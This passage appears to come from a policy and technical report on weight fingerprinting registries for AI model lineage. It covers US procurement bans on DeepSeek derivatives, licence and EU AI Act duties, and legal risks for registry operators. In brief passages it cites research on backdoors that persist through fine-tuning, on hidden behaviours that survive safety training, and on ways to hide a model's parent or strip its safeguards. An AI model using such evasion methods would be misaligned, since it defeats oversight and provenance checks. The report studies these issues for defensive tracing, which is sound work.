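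The DHS wording is easiest to apply to a fine-tune. If a contractor sold agencies a document-search tool that runs on a fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3, almost any reading of the order would cover it, because the tool would contain DeepSeek's weights in slightly altered form. A weight cosine near 0.99 with DeepSeek-V3 would reveal the connection even if the contractor had never mentioned it. If users are right about Rakuten AI 3.0, it is another such fine-tune.

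Merges are harder, because the reported text sets no minimum share. Most merges combine models of the same shape, so a hobbyist is more likely to use one of DeepSeek's small R1 distillations, which are built on Qwen or Llama, than the huge DeepSeek-V3. If DeepSeek's training changed a Qwen model's weight vector by 10 per cent of its length, and a merge gives the resulting model a one-tenth share, DeepSeek's contribution is about 1 per cent of the length of the merged weight vector. A database of base models would return Qwen. Merge decomposition might recover the one-tenth share, but only if the investigator had already listed the distillation as a candidate. A lawyer would still have to decide whether a one-tenth share is enough for the text to apply.

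A model trained on DeepSeek's outputs may contain no DeepSeek weights. NVIDIA's OpenCodeReasoning models, for example, have Qwen weights but were trained on answers generated by DeepSeek's R1, according to NVIDIA's documentation. A broad reading of the order would cover them because NVIDIA used a DeepSeek model to develop them, but a reading based on weights would not. A weight fingerprint would trace them only to Qwen. NVIDIA disclosed the link to DeepSeek, but a less open publisher could leave it out.

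A search also needs to cover intermediate models. For example, NVIDIA built AceReason-Nemotron-7B on DeepSeek's distillation of a Qwen model. If the order covers any model that contains DeepSeek's weights, it would seem to cover this one, even though the publisher is American and the root of the model's family is Qwen. An investigator could detect the link to DeepSeek by checking whether the model is closer to DeepSeek's distillation than to the original Qwen model. A database without an entry for the distillation would correctly identify Qwen as the root but miss the link needed to apply the order.

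### What contractors have to check

DHS addressed the order to agencies, but a standard contract clause extends the duty to their suppliers. The clause, *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), is part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing. It covers information technology in general, including cloud services.

Suppliers must make a "reasonable inquiry", which means looking for relevant information they already possess. They do not have to conduct an internal audit or pay for an outside one. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, a company declares that it has made this inquiry by submitting an offer.

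This is a low standard for AI models. A contractor could read the model card, the configuration file and its own purchase records, find no mention of DeepSeek, and truthfully declare that it had found nothing. The definition doesn't seem to require a fingerprint scan. But a contractor that has run one possesses the result and can hardly ignore it, so the rule gives a worried contractor a reason not to run one. An agency that wants better evidence could ask for a scan in the contract.

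The same commentary takes "use" to mean use in performing the government contract, which would still let a supplier run a DeepSeek derivative for unrelated work. Another commentary in the National Law Review treats the scope of "use" as unclear. It was written after the first order of this kind, which banned products of the software company Acronis in September 2025.

New orders can appear while a contract is running. Mondaq's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains* notes that contractors must check for them at least every three months. A supplier that keeps a fingerprint of every model it uses could repeat its ancestry search each time without downloading the models again.

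The government proposed in June 2026 to apply one reasonable-inquiry standard to all its supply-chain bans, with 72 hours to report a violation, according to LexBlog's *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (2026). A basic scan takes minutes, well within that deadline, but working out whether a merged model contains a small share of a banned one may take longer.

Agencies can ask for an exception if, for example, removing a product would disrupt a critical task. Bot Mutiny reports that they had 60 days to ask after the order was issued. If that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before suppliers could read the order in the Federal Register. An agency that first learned of a product's DeepSeek ancestry in November may therefore have had no clear way to keep using the product.

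### Country labels and the Nemotron study

Most of the dangers that DHS listed don't depend on ancestry. The department warned that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that people's prompts could carry sensitive data there, and that Chinese law gives the authorities broad access to company infrastructure. An agency that runs a DeepSeek derivative on its own computers, with no connection to the company, avoids these problems. DHS also warned that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". A derivative could inherit that risk through the weights, whoever hosts it.

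Chang and colleagues argue that a single country label mixes up such risks. They report that 27 of the 46 Nemotron models in VAIL's behavioural catalogue have Qwen weights. A buyer who sorted models by publisher would label all 46 American.

Across all 46 models, Qwen models made up 21.7 per cent of the nearest neighbours, or 1.46 times their share of the catalogue. Cisco's weight signals gave a ratio of 1.27 for 37 Nemotron models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.56, so that result could be due to chance. Both methods found a clear excess for the models with documented Qwen weights.

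For comparison, Google's models in VAIL's catalogue had exactly the expected share of Qwen neighbours, and Meta's had 0.15 times the expected share. The excess of Qwen neighbours around Nemotron therefore doesn't arise merely because Qwen models are common or resemble all other models.

The averages hide wide variation between individual models:

| Documented base | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco |
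|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0–54% (27 models) | 7–33% (22 models) |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 1–38% (10 models) | 7–33% (9 models) |
| Llama | 0–18% (9 models) | 0% (6 models) |

In Cisco's results, the ranges for Qwen-based models and NVIDIA's own models are identical, so an agency couldn't use a Qwen share of 20 per cent to decide which group an unknown model belongs to. It would need to compare the model directly with the suspected parent. The study also includes many close variants from the same series, so its confidence intervals are too narrow.

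Chang and colleagues don't say whether governments should restrict foreign models. Their advice is to match the evidence to the worry:

- For data leaks, service cut-offs or legal pressure, investigators should find out who hosts, updates and controls the system.
- For inherited flaws, they should trace the weights and training data and test the model's behaviour.
- For dependence on a supplier, they should ask which upstream models and licences are critical and how easily the user could replace them.
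- For sanctions or industrial policy, a government can use the publisher's country directly, since the publisher is the target.

This division is sensible, and it shows a mismatch in the DeepSeek order. The ban on third-party products would make most sense as protection against inherited flaws, but most of DHS's stated reasons concern data sent to China. If DHS explained which risk the phrase "developed using" was meant to address, agencies could decide the hard cases much more easily.

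### Licence conditions

The licence duties attached to a model depend on its exact parent. The Apache 2.0 licence, which Alibaba uses for many Qwen models, mainly requires people who redistribute a model to keep its notices and mark the files they changed. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires anyone who distributes a model built on Llama 3.1 to start the new model's name with "Llama", display "Built with Llama" and include a copy of the licence. Users must also follow Meta's list of prohibited uses, and companies that already had over 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 was released need separate permission from Meta.

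The names in Chang and colleagues' list show the effect. All nine of NVIDIA's Llama-based models in VAIL's catalogue have names that start with "Llama", but only one of the 27 Qwen-based models has "Qwen" in its name. Someone searching by name would therefore miss nearly all the Qwen-based models in this group.

A licensor can learn most of what it needs to know about a model's ancestry from a weight fingerprint, provided the fingerprint identifies the right release. For example, Meta's licence for Llama 2 prohibited using the model's outputs to improve other language models, while the Llama 3.1 licence allows this if the new model's name starts with "Llama". Knowing only that a model belongs to the Llama family would leave its licence terms uncertain. A database should therefore store each release's licence alongside its fingerprint, including the licence text at the time of release.

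Some licences also cover models that contain none of the licensor's weights. Meta's naming rule for Llama 3.1 applies to models trained on Llama's outputs. Google's terms for Gemma 3 treat a model as a derivative if someone trained it on Gemma's outputs to make it perform like Gemma. A weight comparison can't test compliance with these conditions, or with conditions about the licensee's business. For example, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. A fingerprint could show that a product's weights come from Kimi K2, but checking its user numbers and revenue would require the company's records.

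Licence information fades quickly as people build on each other's models. An audit of 2.1 million repositories found that evidence of restrictions halved every 1.31 generations. If that rate is constant, the share left after n generations is

2^(−n/1.31)

or 59 per cent after one generation, 35 per cent after two and 20 per cent after three. A missing notice doesn't prove that a publisher broke the licence, since the original terms may not have required that particular notice. But a user three steps down the chain will often have no sign that any restriction exists.

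Finding the licence terms that apply to a model is one of the best uses for a fingerprint database. Even if a search finds only the root of the family, the user can look up the first developer's terms. Developers of intermediate models may have added restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use, so the user should treat the root's licence as the minimum to check. For a merge, the user has to check the terms of every parent.

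### EU rules on modified models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to give documentation to companies that build on those models. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider, depending on how much compute the modification used. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original model.

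If the modifier doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model, it uses a threshold of a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is in the Act's "systemic risk" category for the most capable models. If the original isn't in that category, the new provider has to document only the modification.

Applying the threshold requires knowing which model the modifier started from, how much compute went into that model, and how much went into the modification. A fingerprint can identify the original model, and its developer may have published the compute used to train it. The compute used for the modification can't be determined from the weights, even if an investigator can calculate exactly how they changed.

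Code Llama illustrates the problem. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. If the model's size stays the same, the ratio of compute is simply the ratio of tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Code Llama on another 500 billion, so the modification took about a quarter of the original compute. That is below one third, although the weight delta is about 79 per cent as long as the parent.

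Cursor's Composer 2 exceeds the threshold if, as Cursor's vice-president said, only about a quarter of its compute went into the base. The remaining work would then have taken about three times as much compute as the base, or nine times the threshold. Even if outsiders had the weights and could measure the delta, they could not reliably convert it into compute. Reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute to generate and grade answers before each small change to the weights, and a developer can also reduce the size of each training step.

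Regulators therefore need training records to apply the threshold. A fingerprint is most useful before they have those records, when a company presents a model as entirely its own. A match with an earlier release would give regulators a reason to ask for the records.

### The US advisory on distillation

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of what they called malicious distillation. According to Bot Mutiny, the agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from leading US models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. DHS doesn't cite the advisory in its DeepSeek order.

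Weight fingerprints can't be used to test this accusation. The best-known US models are closed, so a public database doesn't have their weights to compare. Even if it did, distillation doesn't copy the original model's weights.

One claim to check is that the companies sent the requests, and the natural evidence for that is the US developers' own logs of accounts and traffic. The other is that the companies used the answers for training, which logs alone can't show. Behavioural comparison might help, but Wu and colleagues' test couldn't reliably tell models distilled from DeepSeek from other models. A model may also pick up another model's habits from text that people have posted online, even if its developer never queried that model.

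The small quantity of text makes the task even harder. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 13 trillion that Huawei reported using for Pangu. Developers often use such text late in training, where it can have a large effect, but there is no reason to expect an obvious trace throughout the model. A watermark added before the requests began would have given the US developers a better test.

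If a government responded to the accusation by restricting the six companies' models, officials could use fingerprints to trace those models' open-weight derivatives. This would identify products that inherited weights from an accused company, but it wouldn't be evidence that the accusation was true.

### Warning users, counting altered models and tracing incidents

Security teams can use ancestry to warn people who run derivatives of a popular base model when someone finds a flaw in it. Only about a quarter of the Hub's repositories have usable base-model metadata, so warnings that rely on it would probably miss most derivatives. A database of weight fingerprints could find many of the rest.

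The warning should tell users to test their models, since a derivative may not have inherited the flaw. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors planted in a pretrained model survived fine-tuning (Kurita and colleagues, 2020) and hidden behaviours survived safety training (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had built these behaviours on purpose, and ordinary flaws may disappear more easily. A flaw in a chat template spreads differently, so the database would need its template records to find the affected models.

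A database could also help to estimate how many published models have had their safeguards removed. Hurtado's audit, with its 90 per cent detection rate and 11 per cent false-alarm rate, could supply a raw count once a fingerprint search has identified each model's parent. If p is the true share of altered models, the share the audit flags is

f = 0.90p + 0.11(1 − p)

which gives p = (f − 0.11)/0.79. Suppose the audit flags 15,000 of 100,000 derivatives. The formula then gives about 5,100 altered models. Roughly 10,400 of the flags would be false, so a list of the flagged models would be unfair to many publishers, but the total could still be useful.

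That estimate is sensitive to the error rates. If the audit wrongly flags 13 per cent of harmless models instead of 11, the same 15,000 flags imply only about 2,600 altered models. An operator would have to measure the false-alarm rate on a large sample of harmless derivatives before publishing any total.

After an incident, investigators may want to know which model someone used and whether others are still downloading it. If they recover the weight files, they can look for an exact copy by hash and then search for the parent model. Comparing the two models' weights may show whether someone had weakened the model's refusals. If investigators recover only text the model wrote, current fingerprints are unlikely to identify the model, especially without the rest of the conversation. Even a perfect match identifies only the model, so investigators need other evidence to show who ran it.

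*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), written partly by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a broader case for this kind of tracking. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or switch the model off. A developer that has released weights can do none of this for copies on other people's machines. The paper therefore lists monitoring of the open-weight ecosystem among the problems that need better technical tools, alongside safer training and better testing before release.

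The most worrying copies may never reach a registry. Someone can download a model, remove its safeguards and run it without uploading anything, and a person planning serious harm has good reason to keep it private. A count of altered models on the Hub would miss these copies, and a warning sent to publishers wouldn't reach the people using them.

The objection rules out using a registry as a complete census or as an early warning of a private attack, but it is weaker against the other uses. People who lack the skill to remove safeguards depend on versions that others publish, and a registry can find those. A company with a private derivative can download the reference fingerprints and check its own model without revealing it to anyone. If investigators later seize a private copy, they can still match it to a public parent, because the parent's fingerprint is already in the database.

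## Who could run a registry, and the legal risks of running one

Anyone with a laptop can compare two public models, but a registry needs an operator to maintain the reference database, publish findings about other people's work and respond to those who dispute them. The choice of operator affects which models the registry can cover and how much people will trust it.

### Four possible operators

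| Operator | Access to models | Funding | Main conflict of interest | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting platform | Every file on its own site, including private ones | Subscriptions and investors | Publishers are its customers | Users worldwide, but no models hosted elsewhere |
| Security company | Public files and whatever customers share | Sales of security products | Alarms help to sell its products | Wherever it has customers |
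| Public body | Closed models too, if a law lets it demand them | Taxes | National industrial and foreign policy | Limited outside its own territory |
| Independent non-profit | Public files and voluntary submissions | Grants, donations or members' fees | Donors may also develop models | Can work anywhere, but can't compel anyone |

A hosting platform can check models earliest. Hugging Face already hashes large files and scans uploads for malware. It could fingerprint a model without downloading anything, before the publisher can delete it. Its independence is less certain, since Google and NVIDIA, which publish models there, invested in it in 2023. In China, Alibaba runs the model-sharing site ModelScope and also makes Qwen, so it would have had a stake in any ruling by ModelScope on Huawei's Pangu.

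Hosts also have a legal reason not to check uploads too closely. US and EU law shield them from liability for what users upload, but they can lose this protection if they know about a specific infringement and do nothing. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, voluntary checks don't by themselves remove the protection, though a host may have to act on what it finds. The Act also requires hosts to give reasons when they remove or hide an upload, and all but small platforms must offer a complaints procedure.

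A security company has the technical staff to run a registry, but it may have to judge its own products. Cisco, for example, publishes Foundation-Sec-8B, a security model built on Llama 3.1. Chinese developers may also doubt a US company's verdicts while US agencies are removing Chinese models.

In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues propose registries as a tool for governments. A regulator with the right powers could demand training records, which would have been the best evidence about Pangu. But governments also want their own industries to succeed, and a government's power over foreign publishers mostly depends on what they offer in its country. For instance, China's cyberspace authorities can act against providers who make a non-compliant model available in China, according to DLA Piper's *Can AI training result in copyright infringement* (2026).

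An independent non-profit could be the most neutral operator if it had many funders. It would also be the easiest to intimidate with legal threats, since defending against a single lawsuit could cost more than its annual budget.

None of the four possible operators combines full access with independence, so dividing the work seems best. Platforms could compute each model's fingerprint at upload, using a published method. A non-profit with members in several countries could maintain the reference database and hear disputes. Regulators could demand records when a legal duty depends on a model's ancestry or modification.

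### Lessons from malware signatures and image hashes

Security companies have shared malware signatures for decades. Anyone can submit a suspicious file or report a false alarm to ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner that Cisco maintains. Cisco's analysts decide which signatures to publish, and anyone can download them. Google's VirusTotal shows the results of dozens of scanners side by side and leaves each maker to correct its own scanner's mistakes. A fingerprint registry could likewise review public submissions before listing them and show the results of several tools together.

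VirusTotal also shares uploaded files with paying customers, so a company that checks a confidential file may disclose it to them. A model registry can avoid this problem if users compute fingerprints on their own machines and compare them with a downloaded database.

Errors in a shared list can spread faster than corrections. In April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released an update that wrongly flagged a Windows system file as a virus and disabled computers around the world. McAfee withdrew the update the same day, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand.

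Lists of illegal images are much more closed. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that collects fees from member companies, has trained analysts assess images of child sexual abuse before adding their hashes to a list. Members use the list to block copies, but the public can't search it. The charity hears appeals. In December 2008 it added a Wikipedia page showing an album cover to its separate list of blocked web addresses, then took it off the list four days later after protests.

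The secrecy makes sense for images that outsiders can't lawfully view, but less so for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. A copy of an illegal image is also illegal, while a derivative of a known model is usually legitimate, so a platform shouldn't block a model just because its fingerprint matches.

### Do developers have rights in their weights?

If copyright doesn't cover a model's weights, copying them to compute a fingerprint can't infringe the developer's copyright. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that US courts have set no precedent on whether it does. It is settled that US copyright requires a human author and doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and that the US has no separate database right.

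Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright doesn't protect most model weights, because developers choose the data and the training method but an algorithm sets the individual numbers. The best counterargument is that copyright covers the ones and zeros of a compiled program, which people can't readily read either. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. Their reply seems persuasive, though a court could disagree.

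EU copyright law raises similar problems, but the EU also has a database right. Under Directive 96/9, someone who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can, for 15 years, stop others from taking a substantial part of it. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, a legal blog post, argues that weights could qualify.

That argument has to overcome a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that only money spent on collecting existing data counts, not money spent on creating data. Training seems to create the weights, but the blog post argues that they represent information already in the training data. This stretches the idea of collecting rather far. Even if the argument succeeded, only makers based in the EU would benefit, so the French developer Mistral might have the right, but Meta and DeepSeek would not.

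These doubts also limit what a licensor can do with a fingerprint match. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, the licensor has to rely on contract, and a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who downloaded a model from a re-uploader may not have agreed to any terms. Henderson and Lemley add that federal copyright law may override some of these contract claims. As of early 2025, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its terms of use.

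### Other people's works inside the weights

A model may also have memorised songs, pictures or articles from its training data. In that case, downloading the weights might copy those works, whoever owns the model.

Courts disagree on whether weights contain copies in the legal sense. On 31 July 2026 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music-rights society, against the music generator Suno. According to CMS, a law firm, the judges treated protected songs held in the model as unlawful copies. The judgment isn't final, and GEMA's case against OpenAI is pending on appeal, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*.

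The English High Court reached the opposite result in 2025, in Getty Images' case against the maker of Stable Diffusion. It held that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

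An EU-wide answer may take longer. In a non-binding opinion, an adviser to the Court of Justice concluded that training involves acts of reproduction (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*), but also advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that the claimant's articles had been used for it. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives a second reason, that training isn't an "online use" of press articles.

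In the US, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that if a model contains a copy of a work, downloading the model's weights makes another copy. A registry operator could still rely on fair use. In 2009 a US appeals court held that the company behind the plagiarism checker Turnitin could store whole student essays to compare new essays with them. A fingerprint registry has a similar purpose and keeps far less of the original, so the precedent is helpful, though it doesn't concern AI models.

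European operators may be able to use copyright exceptions for text and data mining (automated analysis to extract information). One EU exception covers research organisations, and another covers anyone with lawful access unless the rights holder has opted out. Computing statistics from weights seems to fit the definition, but this is untested. The UK exception covers only non-commercial research, so it could help a university but probably not Cisco.

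An operator can reduce the risk by downloading less of each model. modelDNA reads about 1 or 2 per cent of a large model in scattered blocks, which seem unlikely to contain a recognisable song.

### Licences and site terms

Ordinary open licences such as Apache 2.0 allow people to download and study a model. The legal risk is greater with gated models, where users must accept the developer's terms before downloading. If those terms ban some kind of analysis, a registry operator who accepts them and does it anyway may breach a contract, even if copyright doesn't cover the weights. In its dataset card on Hugging Face, Cisco tells users to check the terms of the original models before redistributing work derived from the fingerprints.

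Collecting data automatically from a website can breach the site's terms even if it doesn't violate computer-crime law. In a US dispute over the networking site LinkedIn, an appeals court concluded in 2022 that collecting public profiles this way probably didn't violate the federal computer-crime law. Later that year, a trial court found that the company collecting them had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. A registry should therefore use a host's official download tools, respect its rate limits and ask permission for very large scans.

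### What the stored fingerprints contain, and who owns them

Bin Adil and Aamir call their database "license-clean" because, they say, it contains no weights. It does contain sampled values, but far too few to run the model. If copyright doesn't cover weights, storing these values copies nothing the developer owns.

The EU database right also seems a small risk. A fingerprint is a tiny part of the model, although the law also restricts repeated taking of small parts. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that even copying a substantial part infringes only if it threatens the maker's ability to recover its investment. People don't use a fingerprint in place of a model, so such a threat would be hard to show. A cautious operator could store only summaries instead of samples, but then couldn't decompose merges from its stored data.

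The operator may have rights in the registry itself. US copyright can protect a creative selection or arrangement of facts but not the facts, so a competitor could probably reuse the individual measurements. An EU operator has a better claim to the EU database right than a model developer does, because the operator measures models that already exist. In 2013 the English Court of Appeal treated recording goals at football matches as obtaining data, not creating it, and measuring published weights looks similar.

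Cisco is a US company, so the EU database right would not normally protect a database it makes. The company has released its model fingerprints under a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with credit. Such terms suit a registry because other people can take over the data if the operator closes.

### Liability for a false match

Bin Adil and Aamir call false matches between independent models of the same design their "defamation-risk surface", and they won't release a version of their tool that produces such a match in its synthetic tests. If a registry automatically published the 345 false matches from the earlier scanning example, each would give a different publisher a reason to complain.

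In England, a company suing for defamation must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. The defendant can then prove that the statement is true or use another defence, such as honest opinion or publication in the public interest. Peer-reviewed statements in scientific journals have special protection that a registry's automatic results would lack.

US law gives operators more protection. On matters of public concern, the claimant usually has to prove that the statement is false and that the defendant was at fault. A company suing over lost business normally also has to prove specific losses. US courts refuse to enforce foreign defamation judgments that fall short of US free-speech standards, although this doesn't protect the operator's property abroad.

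The outcome of such cases can depend on wording. In 2023 one US appeals court rejected a drug maker's claim over journal articles that called its painkiller no better than alternatives, because the articles expressed scientific opinions and disclosed the data behind them. That same year, another court held in a dispute between two security companies that calling a competitor's software "malicious" or a "threat" could be a false statement of fact.

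modelDNA's phrase "statistically consistent with derivation from", shown with the score and its background, is closer to the first case. A bare "Confirmed Match" is closer to the second. An operator should never add that someone stole a model, since a derivative may have its parent's permission. Yoon and colleagues took an even greater risk in the Pangu dispute when they wrote that Huawei staff probably knew of misconduct.

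German courts give product testers considerable freedom if their tests are neutral, competent and aimed at accuracy. An independent registry that applied the same procedure to every publisher would have a good argument for similar treatment.

### Lineage scores in court

A US federal court would decide whether to admit an expert's testimony about lineage under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side offering it has to show that, more likely than not:

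- the expert's knowledge will help the court;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- the methods are reliable;
- the expert has applied them reliably to the case.

Judges also often ask whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is, whether it has passed peer review, what standards control its use, and whether specialists accept it.

Weight comparison does fairly well on these questions. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and Zeng and colleagues' work on weight cosines appeared at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed conference. The evidence on error rates is much weaker, because the benchmarks are small and the developers ran them. A court would probably let an expert testify who explained Orion's cosine of 0.998, the background of 0.003 and the low-rank difference from Heron. It might exclude one who offered only a "75 per cent match" from Cisco's Kit, because that score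 isn't a calibrated probability.

Even if a US court admits fingerprint evidence, the other side can still challenge it. Some US states use a different test, based mainly on whether specialists generally accept the method, and new fingerprints could have more trouble passing it. English civil courts have no direct equivalent of Rule 702. They decide whether expert evidence is needed and how much weight it deserves, while German courts usually appoint their own expert. In both countries, the parties are therefore likely to argue more about how convincing a score is than about whether the judge may consider it.

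### Personal data about uploaders

Cisco says on its dataset card that the fingerprints are meant to contain no personal data. That is plausible for a database of base models from companies. But a registry of derivatives would list many individual uploaders, whose usernames often form part of a model's address.

Under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, a username is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to a person. A registry operator covered by the law needs a legal basis for holding such data, most likely a legitimate interest in tracing models. The operator must also keep the data accurate, tell people that it holds their data unless this would take disproportionate effort, and deal with requests for correction or deletion. Although these duties are settled, it is unclear how an authority would balance an uploader's objection against the public's interest in a model's ancestry.

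The law can also apply to operators outside the EU, for example if they offer their service to people there. It sets special limits on data about criminal offences, which is another reason not to label an uploader a copyright thief. The simplest precaution is to identify models by file hash and keep usernames in a separate field that the operator can hide.

### What to store, and how to verify it

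Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, point out that it isn't clear what a registry of changing models should store or how anyone could verify the information. They also ask how large an update must be to need tracking.

Part of the answer is to separate entries by how people can check them:

| Type of information | Example | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|
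| Facts about files | Hashes, dimensions, chat template | Recompute them from the files |
| Measurements | Fingerprints, weight cosines | Rerun the same version of the tool |
| Inferences | Likely parent, LoRA rank | Use a second method and compare with unrelated models |
| Training history | Data, compute, order of steps | Examine records made during training |

Training history is the hardest to verify. Someone can often recover a computer program's build log by rebuilding the program, but training includes randomness, so the original record is the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was made, according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026). It is therefore much easier to confirm a merge or a simple quantization by rerunning the developer's scripts than to confirm a long training run that way.

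A developer could also falsify the record. Proof-of-learning, a technique from 2021, is meant to let developers prove that they did the computation behind a set of weights. Reuel and colleagues report that other researchers soon found ways to fake such proofs with little computation. A proposed defence tests what the model has memorised and fixes its starting weights and the order of its training data in advance, but its designers tested it only against one attack at a time.

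Another proposal is for developers to save hashed snapshots of a model during training, along with a record of how they trained it. A neutral computing centre could then check whether that training would have produced the final weights. Randomness in training and the size of the largest models make this check difficult, and it can't be done for a model whose developer kept no snapshots.

For a closed model, secure hardware could issue a certificate for the exact version that an auditor tested. The registry would store the certificate, and users could compare it with the certificate attached to each answer. If the system changed in any way, the two would no longer match. This would be expensive to run, and companies may update their models more often than auditors can test them.

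Small updates are easier to handle because a registry can give every changed file a new version number but repeat the lineage test only if the weights change. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* proposes semantic version numbers, which by convention distinguish major changes from minor ones.

### Open or secret methods

Anyone can rerun a modelDNA verdict with one command and a fixed version of the database, which gives an accused publisher a fair chance to find a mistake. This also helps people who want to hide a copy, because they can alter it, test it and repeat until the match disappears, and the operator of a downloadable database never sees these attempts.

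Cisco lists some likely ways of hiding a model's parent, including rewriting the metadata, replacing the tokenizer and chaining modifications together. Bin Adil and Aamir also cite a 2025 study by Nasery and colleagues in which attacks defeated fingerprints that people had thought robust.

A registry may not be able to keep its fingerprinting method secret for long. In August 2021, outsiders extracted Apple's image-matching algorithm from its software and quickly produced different images with the same hash. Secrecy is also unfair to the accused. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court gave a murder defendant's experts access to the source code of the DNA software used against him, on condition that they kept it confidential.

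The fairest compromise is for a registry to use secret tests only to choose which models to examine more closely, and to base every published finding on a method that the accused can rerun. Some careful copiers will escape, but a registry that accuses people on evidence they can't examine would deserve little trust.

### Notice, reply and correction

Suppose a registry's scan matches Orion with Heron. Before publishing the result, the operator could follow this procedure:

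1. A second person repeats the test on files with recorded hashes, then uses a different method to check the match.
2. The operator sends Orion's publisher the scores, the background, the tool's version and the name of the suspected parent.
3. The publisher has two weeks to reply. The operator can shorten this if the match concerns a serious security flaw.
4. If the publisher offers confidential training records, an outside reviewer examines them, as Upstage allowed people to do in Seoul.
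5. The operator publishes the finding with the publisher's reply beside it, or records the result as unresolved.
6. Either side can appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision.

A publisher might not answer, and silence isn't evidence of copying. The operator should repeat old tests when it adds reference models or changes its method, since a newly added model may be a better match than Heron.

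If a finding proves wrong, the operator can withdraw it, hide the uploader's name and leave a short notice explaining the error. It can keep the original evidence in a restricted archive for as long as someone might bring a claim, because deleting the whole entry would destroy evidence that the publisher might need to show the harm it suffered. Users who downloaded the database earlier will still have the false match, so the search tool should check for withdrawn findings before it displays a result.
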